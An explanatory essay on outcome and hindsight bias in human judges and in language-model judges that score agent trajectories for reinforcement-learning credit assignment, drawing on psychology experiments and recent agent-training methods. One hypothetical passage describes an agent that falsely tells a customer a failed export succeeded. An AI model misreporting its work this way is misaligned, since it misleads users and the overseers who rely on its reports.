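# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in human and language-model judges

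## Judging a decision after its result is known

Outcome bias is the tendency to give a decision's result more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a result was more likely, or easier to foresee, after learning that it happened. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades, mostly in settings where someone has to judge another person after the fact, such as a malpractice suit, an audit, or a review of a manager who hired badly. AI developers have recently created another such setting by having one language model read another's finished run and mark its steps as good or bad, then using the marks to train the model that did the work. The judging model usually knows how the run ended.

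### A sound choice that fails

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by calling software tools. Suppose an agent has to export a customer file every night and can use either of two tools. Tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 60%. The tools cost the same, a failure of either does the same damage, and failures are independent, so a failure one night doesn't make a failure on another night more likely. The agent reads the record of past runs and picks A, and A fails. How should a judge rate the choice?

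Calling A was the right decision. It left a one-in-ten chance of a failed export, compared with four in ten for B, and the agent could not have looked up anything that would have told it the export would fail that night. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote Ward Edwards, a student of decision making, as saying that "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." Edwards thought this was elementary, and Baron and Hershey wanted to know how well people who are not decision analysts observe it.

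Researchers use artificial examples very similar to this one. For *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) wrote 256 recurring tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted both the previous choice of tool and its result, so that a sound choice could fail and a poor one could succeed. Nakayashiki kept only tasks in which one more result could not reverse the ranking of the tools.

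Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the decision maker knew or could have known at the time. An agent that calls B without opening the record has decided badly even if it didn't know that A was better, because it could have found out. An ex ante judgment uses only the information available before the result, while an ex post judgment also uses the result.

Baron and Hershey sort information by whether only the decision maker has it (Actor Information), only the judge has it (Judge Information), or both have it (Joint Information). In the two-tool example, the agent and the judge both know the success rates, only the judge knows about the failure, and the agent has no private knowledge. They argue that the result should play no part in rating the choice under those conditions. If the success rates were not shared, a bad result could be fair evidence of a bad choice, because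 the judge would have to guess what the agent knew.

Courts apply much the same standard. Roese and Vohs (2012) note in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research, that under the law of many nations a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. They describe a physician who testifies that a colleague should have spotted a tumour in an old X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. The physician has seen a later X-ray in which the tumour is unmistakable. A doctor treating the patient today should use the later X-ray, but it is useless for judging the colleague's reading of the earlier one. Similarly, the operator of the two-tool agent should log tonight's failure but not hold it against the agent.

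### Two different errors

Outcome bias is a mistake about how good a decision was, and hindsight bias is a mistake about how predictable its result was. A judge can make either mistake without the other.

A judge can show either bias without the other. A judge with only outcome bias might correctly say that A had a 10% chance of failing, but still rate the choice of A poorly because the export failed. A judge with only hindsight bias might look back at the failure, find signs in the log that A was unreliable, and put its chance of failing at 25%. This judge would still rate the choice of A as sound, because B had a 40% failure rate.

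If the second judge's estimate had moved past 40%, A would have looked like the worse tool and the rating would have fallen too. Baron and Hershey describe two routes by which a result can affect a rating. In the first, knowing about the failure makes failure seem more likely to the judge, so the choice looks reckless. In the second, the result affects the rating directly. A low rating alone does not show which route produced it, so Baron and Hershey told their judges the probabilities to leave only the direct route.

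Current work still uses their comparison, in the form of the outcome-swap test. Researchers show a judge the same record of a decision with opposite results and measure how much the verdict changes. The change counts as an error only if the judge already has all the relevant information that the decision maker had.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) gave hindsight bias an early name, "creeping determinism". People who learn an outcome come to see it as having been more or less inevitable. Fischhoff was as worried about learning as about fairness, because a judge who does not notice this shift cannot tell what to learn from the past.

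Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. In memory distortion, people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict ("I knew it would happen"). A language model that reads a run once, without making a forecast first, has no earlier answer to misremember, so the levels to check for are inevitability and foreseeability, along with the closely related belief that the agent should have known.

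Good results mislead judges in the same way. If the agent had ignored the record, called B and been lucky, a judge with outcome bias would praise the careless choice, and a judge with hindsight bias would overestimate how likely it had been to succeed.

### What an agent does, and what it gets at the end

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the choices that scored well more likely. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the code of a web page. The observation and the history so far make up the state, *s*. The agent then takes an action, *a*, such as clicking a button or sending a search query. The policy, written π(*a* | *s*), is the probability that the agent chooses each possible action in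 each state, and training changes it. If, after the agent reads the tool log, its policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, it will call A on about four nights in five. The trajectory, τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run.

In most agent tasks, the agent receives one reward, or score, per run. The environment returns *R*(τ) = 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. According to *TRCA* (2026), this binary result measures the run as a whole and cannot reliably distinguish what the individual actions contributed.

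Runs are long, which makes this worse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) reports that runs typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In one set-up for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns.

A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, shows what happens to the single number. The method runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average:

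advantage of run *i* = *R*(τ*ᵢ*) − average reward of the group

Every token in the run receives that same advantage. If six of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.75, so each token of a successful run gets +0.25 and each token of a failed run gets −0.75. Zhang gives the example of a run with one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it, all of which get the same penalty. The two-tool agent is the reverse case, since its sound call to A gets the same penalty as everything else it did that night.

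Credit assignment means dividing a run's success or failure among its steps, and each step's share is its credit. The problem is older than language models. A program that learns checkers from wins and losses has to work out which moves contributed to the result. Over enough runs, chance averages out, and calls to A lead to success more often than calls to B. But each run takes time and money, and an agent that makes a hundred decisions per run needs a great many runs.

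### Why developers ask a judge to look back

There are other ways to find out which steps mattered, but each has drawbacks. People can label the steps by hand, but this is expensive and must be repeated for every new environment. A developer can restart a run from the middle many times and count how often it succeeds, but web pages change and outside services time out, so the restarted run may not start from the same state. Checking each step as it comes works for mathematics, where one can check whether a line follows from the one before. It seldom works for agents because, as Zhang points out, whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns.

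Developers have therefore turned to model judges, which are language models that they ask to score or criticise an answer, a decision or a trajectory. In particular, they have turned to hindsight judges, which see how a run ended before scoring its steps. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for judging in hindsight because a judge who reads the finished run can see the consequences that the agent had to anticipate. One of their tasks is to put a heated mug on a table. When the agent is standing at the table with a cold mug, walking to the microwave looks like a detour, but a judge who has read the whole run knows that the task required it.

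*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge of this kind to train agents that answer questions by searching. A language model whose weights stay fixed during training reads the question, the agent's whole run and the correct answer, then marks each action Good or Bad. Good counts as 1 and Bad as 0, and the method divides each mark by the run's total, so four good actions receive about a quarter each. It then blends these shares with the ordinary reward for the whole run. Scoring actions separately is sensible because a failed run can contain useful searches and a successful one can contain wasted ones.

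In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers instruct a model to act as a coach. They show it what the agent saw at one step, what the agent did, and everything that followed, and ask whether it would suggest the same action again. Tan and colleagues instead write the successful ending into the model's prompt and compute the probability that the model then assigns to each action the agent took. This estimates the hindsight probability, which is the probability that the agent took a given action, given the situation and the result that followed. Actions with a high score relative to the rest of the run receive extra credit.

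The right answer depends on how the question is worded. A judge asked whether calling A helped to export the file is correct to say no. But the answer is yes if the question is whether a coach would advise calling A again in the same situation, or whether the call was sound given what the agent knew. A developer who asks whether the call helped, and treats the answer as a verdict on whether it was sound, will mark down a good decision even with a flawless judge. The answers mostly agree when an action reliably produces its consequences, as heating a mug does, and diverge when chance also affects the result.

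Zhang also argues that an action that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best one available given what the agent knew. Zhang criticizes most current methods for failing to distinguish a poor decision from a lack of information or from a reasonable attempt to gather it. In the hindsight approach, Zhang writes, knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

### Where a known result can do harm

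Knowing the result of a run can distort several steps between the end of that run and the agent's next attempt. A judge who reads that the agent's choice failed may overestimate how foreseeable the failure was and conclude that the agent should have seen it coming. The judge may also rate the choice lower, whether or not the estimate of foreseeability changes.

Knowing the result can also lead a judge to blame the wrong step. Suppose call A fails at step 3 and the agent receives an error message, but at step 9 it tells the customer that the export succeeded. A judge who knows that the customer complained may blame step 3 and overlook the agent's real fault, which was the false report. The failed call is conspicuous, and everything after it seems to follow from it. Roese and Vohs connect hindsight with this tendency to focus on one cause. People looking ahead allow that many causes may lead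 to many results, but when they look back from a single result, they tend to simplify the story and leave out chance.

The last is what the agent learns. If the judge gives the call to A a negative score, the next training update makes that call slightly less likely. Whether the shift lasts depends on how the judge treats A's many successes and B's more frequent failures, since training adds all of these together. An agent that settled on B would fail on four nights in ten instead of one. Some agents also learn without changing the policy's internal numbers, by writing themselves a note after each run and reading it before the next. Nakayashiki is concerned that a note written after a chance failure may lead later runs to abandon a sound choice. A single note can do this because it isn't averaged with the results of other runs.

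Whether a result influences a judge, whether it should, and whether that influence changes what the agent learns are three separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. An error in the judge's scores does not necessarily distort training. If a judge takes one point off every step of every failed run, the outcome has influenced the scores, and wrongly so if the record was complete. But the steps within each run keep their order, so a training method that compares steps only within a run would learn nothing false from them.

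## How people judge decisions when they know the outcome

Psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome affects people's judgments of surgery, bets, wars and floods. It nearly always has some effect, but its size varies widely between experiments, and one recent attempt to replicate a classic study found almost none.

### Surgery and bets

Baron and Hershey ran five studies with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates read 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it, a rate Baron and Hershey chose after pilot tests to make the decision look difficult. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

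The students rated each decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"), with 0 meaning that the opposite decision would have been equally good. The instructions reminded them to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. On average, they rated the physician's decision as mildly correct (0.85) when the patient lived and about as good as its opposite (−0.05) when he died. When the patient made the choice himself, the averages were 1.00 when he lived and 0.75 when he died.

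Across the seven pairs of matching cases, a good outcome raised students' ratings by 0.70 points on average. The design probably reduced this effect, because every student rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, the success higher in 44%, and the failure higher in 9%.

The later studies varied the decisions, the scale and the design.

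| Study | Participants | What they judged | Average gain from a good ending | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | 3.50 to 4.97, by type of case | 6 to 8% |
| 3 | 40 | Bets for money | 9.91 | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | 2.90 | 5% |
| 4 | 29 | The physician's future competence | 3.41 | 3% |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | More willing after wins, less after losses | – |

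The second study included a case in which the right answer follows from arithmetic. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability is 20% or more. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. If the X-ray is positive, the probability of cancer is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

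Even a positive result would leave her below the threshold, so the test cannot change her treatment and isn't worth its cost and risk. The students still rated physicians higher for ordering it. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave a physician who ordered the test 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. A physician who skipped it got −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. Outcome bias moved these ratings by 6 to 8 points, while the mistaken belief that testing was the better choice moved them by around 20.

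Readers of a medical story may suspect that a real physician would know more than the story mentions, so Baron and Hershey used bets on a fair roulette wheel in their third study. In one, a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The bets also let Baron and Hershey tell students what the other option would have brought. Taking the certain $200 was rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so students marked the man down for missing a prize he couldn't have foreseen. Outcomes affected ratings more for these bets than for surgery. This is evidence against the idea that students were only guessing at hidden information, because the odds on a fair roulette wheel are known.

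A patient's death might also suggest clumsy surgery, so students in the fourth study were told that the physician who made the decision did not operate and had no say in who did. They were also told that the physician knew nothing relevant that they didn't know. In addition to rating the decision, the students predicted the physician's competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. Bad outcomes still lowered the ratings of both the decision and the physician's competence, but the shifts were small, and in 62% of pairs the competence rating did not change.

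In all four studies, the students could see that they were rating the same case with two endings. The fifth study gave each participant only one ending. Students in a class Baron taught on thinking and decision making imagined that another student would choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had the ordinary 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. The other student chose one deck for the first draw and the other deck for the second, and either won both times or lost both times. Participants said whether they would let that student keep choosing for them, at prices from receiving $5 to paying $5.

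When the student starts with the mystery deck, drawing a winning red card is a reason to think that the deck holds more red cards, so a student who wins should stay with it and a student who loses should leave. The imaginary student always left, so the loser made the better decision. Participants still favoured the winner. After wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing. After losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

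### What the students thought they were doing

Most of the students did not believe that outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in the first study, and seven said no while one was unsure. Four of the eight said that they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings had shifted by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of students who had said that outcomes were irrelevant to their ratings, and the outcomes still had an effect. Many of these students admitted that the outcome had probably influenced them and said that they hadn't thought about it until they were asked.

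Some of the minority who defended using outcomes treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Others relied on a rule that outcomes indicate how well someone decided. Baron and Hershey think this is generally a good rule, but they suspect that people learn it where it works and keep applying it where it doesn't.

Baron and Hershey also tested a second explanation, that an outcome directs attention to certain arguments. A death on the operating table would make the risk of death seem a weightier argument, even though the risk was always 8%. Students in the second study rated the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. After a good outcome, they rated the arguments for the decision as more important when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it, and not in the cancer-test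 cases. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

### A larger sample, and expert reviewers

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person read one version and, before rating the decision, had to correctly answer questions about it, including who made the decision and how many patients die. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and ratings of the patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90.

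Psychologists often report this kind of gap as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the replication, *d* was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original 1988 study. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers directly, because participants in the original study saw both endings and could keep their answers consistent.

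The figure for patients is probably the better measure of outcome bias. Readers of the heart case do not learn whether the physician knew more than they did or performed the operation, so a death could reasonably lower their opinion of the physician. It is harder to justify a lower opinion of the patient in this way. The replication also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so its results leave unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

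The replication also makes the original harder to interpret. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants to say, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they should take the outcome into account. The averages were above 4 in every group, and only 44 people, about 6%, answered that they definitely or probably should not. These 44 still rated decisions higher when they succeeded (*d* = 0.64), but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The evidence that outcomes affect ratings is therefore now much stronger than the evidence that people are violating their own standards. Participants were asked whether outcomes should count only after they had given their ratings, and some may have been defending those ratings.

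Members of the public have little practice at judging medical care, so one might expect professionals to do better. Frederick Cheney helped lead a project, begun in 1985, that studied malpractice claims against anaesthesiologists to find out what had gone wrong. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the project relied on independent reviewers, and its investigators wanted to know how much bias the reviewers introduced.

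In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 practising anaesthesiologists who reviewed the cases were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Since the patient was harmed in both versions, the severity of a bad outcome can affect judgments of care even when no good outcome is involved in the comparison.

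### One war with four endings

Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds, but people judging real decisions usually have to estimate them. Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing the outcome distorts such estimates.

Fischhoff's participants read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described some advantages for each side. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and knew how to raid in the mountains. The British officers were used to fighting on the plains, and most of them suffered minor defeats before they learned caution. One group read only this. Four other groups each read one more sentence, which gave a different ending for each group and presented it as true. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each ending had been. The table gives the average answers, in percent, for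 groups of 20 people.

| Ending the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate with peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | **57.2** | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | **38.4** | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | **48.0** | 9.9 |
| Stalemate with peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | **27.0** |

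People who read that the British won, which was the real outcome, thought a British victory had been 23 points more likely than people who read no ending did. But people who believed one of the false endings also thought that ending had been 15 to 17 points more likely, so the passage could support any of the four endings and did not contain subtle clues to the real one.

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they thought that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. On average, an ending's odds roughly doubled. For example, someone who would have given an ending odds of one to four (20%) would give it odds of one to two (about 33%) after learning that it happened. Measured in odds, unlikely endings gained the most. Only about 2% of people gave the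 known ending a probability of 100%.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the ending. They still rated it an average of 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it, which is not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known how things turned out. Those who knew an ending overestimated how likely the others had thought it was, by an average of 8.7 points. People who review someone else's decision are in a similar position when they try to imagine how the situation looked beforehand.

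Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of the effect of knowing the outcome, but these experiments show only that people do not remove it when asked to. A person could notice the effect and still be unable to undo it, as Fischhoff acknowledges in discussing the second experiment. A reviewer who honestly tries to set the outcome aside may fail whether or not they notice its influence.

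### How large hindsight bias is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined the results of 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which it described as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, plus or minus about 0.03. The two averages are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. With a *d* of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

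Even a modest average effect can matter when a decision is close. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated how many people might decide differently because of hindsight bias. Their estimates ranged from nobody to somewhere between 7 and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. Judging a past decision is much more like reading a case history than answering an almanac question, so the overall average may overstate the effect of hindsight bias on such judgments.

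Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given conflicting results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated it with 890 people and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, gives the average *d* in that study as 0.60. *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. When all the comparisons in that study were pooled, *d* was 0.12.

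The original data were also uneven. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the war case showed almost no effect. People who read that the British won and tried to ignore it gave that ending a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from people who read no ending. For two of the other three endings, people who had read the ending rated it slightly less likely than people who had read none. The average effect of 9.2 points came mostly from the Atlanta and psychotherapy cases. Fischhoff could think of no reason for this except sampling error.

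After studying whether scientists' research results looked more expected in retrospect, the hindsight researcher Hartmut Blank and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field seems to have overestimated how general hindsight bias is (quoted by Rubin in a newsletter on research methods). The average effect across decades of experiments is probably not zero, but it would be unwise to assume a particular size for a new kind of judge or case.

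### Building a story that fits the ending

Readers of the Gurkha passage also rated the relevance of each fact in it on a seven-point scale. People who believed that the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average was 4.28 among people who read no ending and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. The lesson from those reverses seems to explain a British victory, but it hardly matters if the British lost.

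Causal model theory, which Nestler, Blank and von Collani proposed in 2008, attributes hindsight bias to the way people explain events. Von der Beck (2018) describes the steps in *I knew it all along*. People who learn of an event want to understand it, so they look for earlier facts that could have caused it. Because they search with the outcome in mind, they mostly find facts that fit it, and they give these facts more weight than facts that pointed elsewhere. The resulting explanation leads so easily to the known outcome that other outcomes are hard to imagine.

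If this is right, people should show little hindsight bias about events they cannot explain, and some evidence supports this. Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can increase the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it. In two studies, Von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much bias as definite knowledge. Von der Beck also found that writers' hindsight bias carries over into their articles, and that reading such an article can increase the reader's own bias.

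A causal story explains one of the three components of hindsight bias better than the others. Roese and Vohs trace their components (memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability) to partly different causes. Memory distortion arises when people cannot retrieve their earlier forecast or when new knowledge has blended with it. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. When asked to recall their estimates weeks or months later, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

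An outcome seems inevitable mainly when people have a well-connected causal story for it. How foreseeable it seems depends on how easily they can think of an explanation. Roese and Vohs describe experiments in which people had to give either two or ten reasons for an outcome. Ten reasons are hard to find, and people asked for ten thought the outcome had been less foreseeable than people asked for two did. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led people to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

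Researchers disagree about how the components of hindsight bias are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with memory distortion at the bottom, inevitability in the middle and foreseeability at the top, and each level includes the one below. Von der Beck objects that a voter can remember their forecast perfectly and still feel that the election result was inevitable.

Hindsight bias can make an outcome seem both inevitable and foreseeable, and these two beliefs affect blame differently. Suppose a car skids on an icy road and crashes. People who think the ice made a crash unavoidable have a reason to excuse the driver, at least for how the driver handled the car. But if they think the driver should have seen the crash coming, they have a reason to condemn the decision to set out.

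### Where the two biases meet

Negligence depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. Suppose a town could build a flood barrier for $100,000, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. If the chance of a flood is 7%, the expected damage is $70,000, which is less than the barrier would cost. The town doesn't build it, and a flood comes. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome doubled, on average, the odds people gave it. If knowing about the flood has the same effect on a juror, the juror will put the chance at about 13% instead of 7%. The expected damage then comes to about $130,000, which is more than the barrier would have cost, so the town looks negligent.

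Hindsight bias caused the whole error here by making the juror misjudge the probability. A juror who also had outcome bias would think worse of the town even after an expert had testified that the chance was 7%.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants to judge in foresight whether precautions against a flood were necessary, and asked others to judge in hindsight. The hindsight group was more likely to find the precautions necessary. Roese and Vohs cite this experiment along with several others on legal decisions in which hindsight bias affected how people saw a defendant's past conduct and made them more punitive.

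Courts also ask what a reasonable person would have done, and knowing the outcome can change the answer. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people who read that the heart operation had succeeded were more inclined to think that most people would have chosen it (an average of 4.04 on a five-point scale) than people who read that it had failed (3.78). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome's effect on ratings. A judge who compares a decision with normal practice may therefore be using a standard that the outcome has already shifted.

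It is hard to show how much of the blame in a real case comes from hindsight. In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had failed to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, argue that the original court, knowing about the earthquake, credited the group with more knowledge than it had. This is plausible, but we can't compare the verdict with one from the same trial without the earthquake, because the trial would not have taken place.

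Experiments can separate the two biases, but few have measured both in the same people. In one that did, discussed by Baron and Hershey, Mitchell and Kalb (1981) had nurses read about another nurse's poor work, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses learned either that the patient had fallen out of bed or that nothing had happened. Those who learned of a fall judged it to have been more likely and held the nurse more responsible. But among nurses who had read the same ending, those who gave higher probabilities did not assign significantly more responsibility. Mitchell and Kalb concluded that the nurses' higher probability judgments after a fall did not explain why they assigned more responsibility.

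Baron and Hershey were not fully persuaded by Mitchell and Kalb. Readers might infer something about the patient from a fall, such as that he was not alert, which the nurse on duty would have known. Calling someone "responsible" can also mean that they deserve punishment rather than that they decided badly. If Mitchell and Kalb were right, however, correcting a judge's estimate of the odds would still leave much of the blame.

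The person who made a decision and the people reviewing it may also be biased in opposite directions about whether a failure was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of a situation that went wrong protect their self-esteem by saying nobody could have seen it coming. Bystanders, including most reviewers, have no such reason to deny that the failure was foreseeable, and they can flatter themselves by claiming they knew it would happen.

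## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

To call a judge biased, we need to know how much the outcome should have changed the verdict. In the two-tool example, it should not have changed the verdict at all, because the judge knew everything the agent knew. Many judges know less. They may not know which option the decision maker chose, how much care went into the choice or what the odds were, and they can infer something about each from the outcome. They should then adjust their verdict, but only as far as this new information justifies.

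### What one failure reveals

Suppose the operator of the export agent gets a message each morning saying only whether the export worked. The operator thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent reads the record of past runs and always calls tool A, while a careless one picks A or B at random with equal probability. Tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 60% of the time, so a careful agent succeeds 90% of the time and a careless one succeeds (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75% of the time.

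Tonight the export fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weighs each possibility by how often it would have produced that evidence:

P(careful | failure) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.05 / 0.175 ≈ 29%

If the export had succeeded, the answer would have been

P(careful | success) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.45 / 0.825 ≈ 55%

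A failure lowers the operator's confidence that the agent is careful by 21 points, and a success raises it by only 5. This is fair, because a careless agent fails two and a half times as often as a careful one, while a careful agent succeeds only 1.2 times as often as a careless one. The operator also expects far more successes than failures, so the small rises and large falls average out to the original 50%. An operator who penalised failures more, without giving more credit for successes, would take longer to recognise a careful agent. If one failure lowered the operator's confidence from 50% to below about 16%, the nine successes that a careful agent averages per failure would not restore it, and the operator would eventually tend to distrust careful agents too.

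One night's success or failure is weak evidence about whether the agent is careful. After 40 nights with 36 successes and 4 failures, the average result for a careful agent, the operator should be about 95% sure that the agent is careful. The operator could find out on the first night by checking the run to see whether the agent opened the record.

Now suppose the operator can see which tool the agent called, but not whether it read the record. A call to A is itself a sign of care, because a careful agent always calls A and a careless one does so half the time. Seeing the call raises the probability of carefulness from 50% to 67%, and the failure then leaves it there:

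P(careful | A, failure) = (0.5 × 1 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.075 ≈ 67%

A fails one time in ten no matter who calls it, so the 0.10 appears in every term and cancels out. If the operator had already accounted for the choice when setting the odds at 50%, the probability would stay at 50%.

A failure can also be evidence of how reliable a tool is. If tool A has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs, its success rate is 90.0%, and one more failure lowers it to 216 of 241, or 89.6%. Tool A would have to fail 120 times in a row for its rate to fall to tool B's 60%.

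An operator should suspect that A has broken long before that. Suppose there was a 1% chance that A had stopped working altogether before the first night's run. One failure raises that chance to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 50%. A then has only a 45% chance of succeeding on the third night, so an agent that knows about both failures should call B. Calling A on the first night was still sound, because the agent had no sign then that A had broken.

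### Judges who know less than the decision maker

Four years after their experiments, Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research that treated judging by outcomes as a bias without showing that it was one. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) quotes them as saying that an outcome can be a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision maker has more information than the judge, or ought to have it. The second condition applies to the export agent when it is careless. It then knows no more than the operator does, but it could have read the record, and a failure is evidence that it didn't.

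Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. It would be a fallacy to conclude from a failed export that the agent was careless, but the failure does make carelessness more likely if careless agents fail more often. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are biased. I agree that researchers can measure how far a verdict moves without a standard of correct judgment, but they need one to call the movement an error.

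Sanchirico, a legal scholar and economist, thinks it is reasonable to use an outcome to judge what someone else knew if that person may have been in a position to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to say everything they knew. Sanchirico illustrates this with two urns, one holding 75 red and 25 black balls and the other the reverse. An experimenter chooses an urn by flipping a coin, privately shows one group a ball from it, and puts the ball back. A second group doesn't know the ball's colour, so it gives red a 50% chance.

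Then everyone sees another ball from the same urn, and it is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the second group should put the chance that the private ball was red at

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The first group formed its belief after its private draw and before the public draw, so the public draw could not have influenced that belief. The second group can still use the public draw as evidence about what the first group believed.

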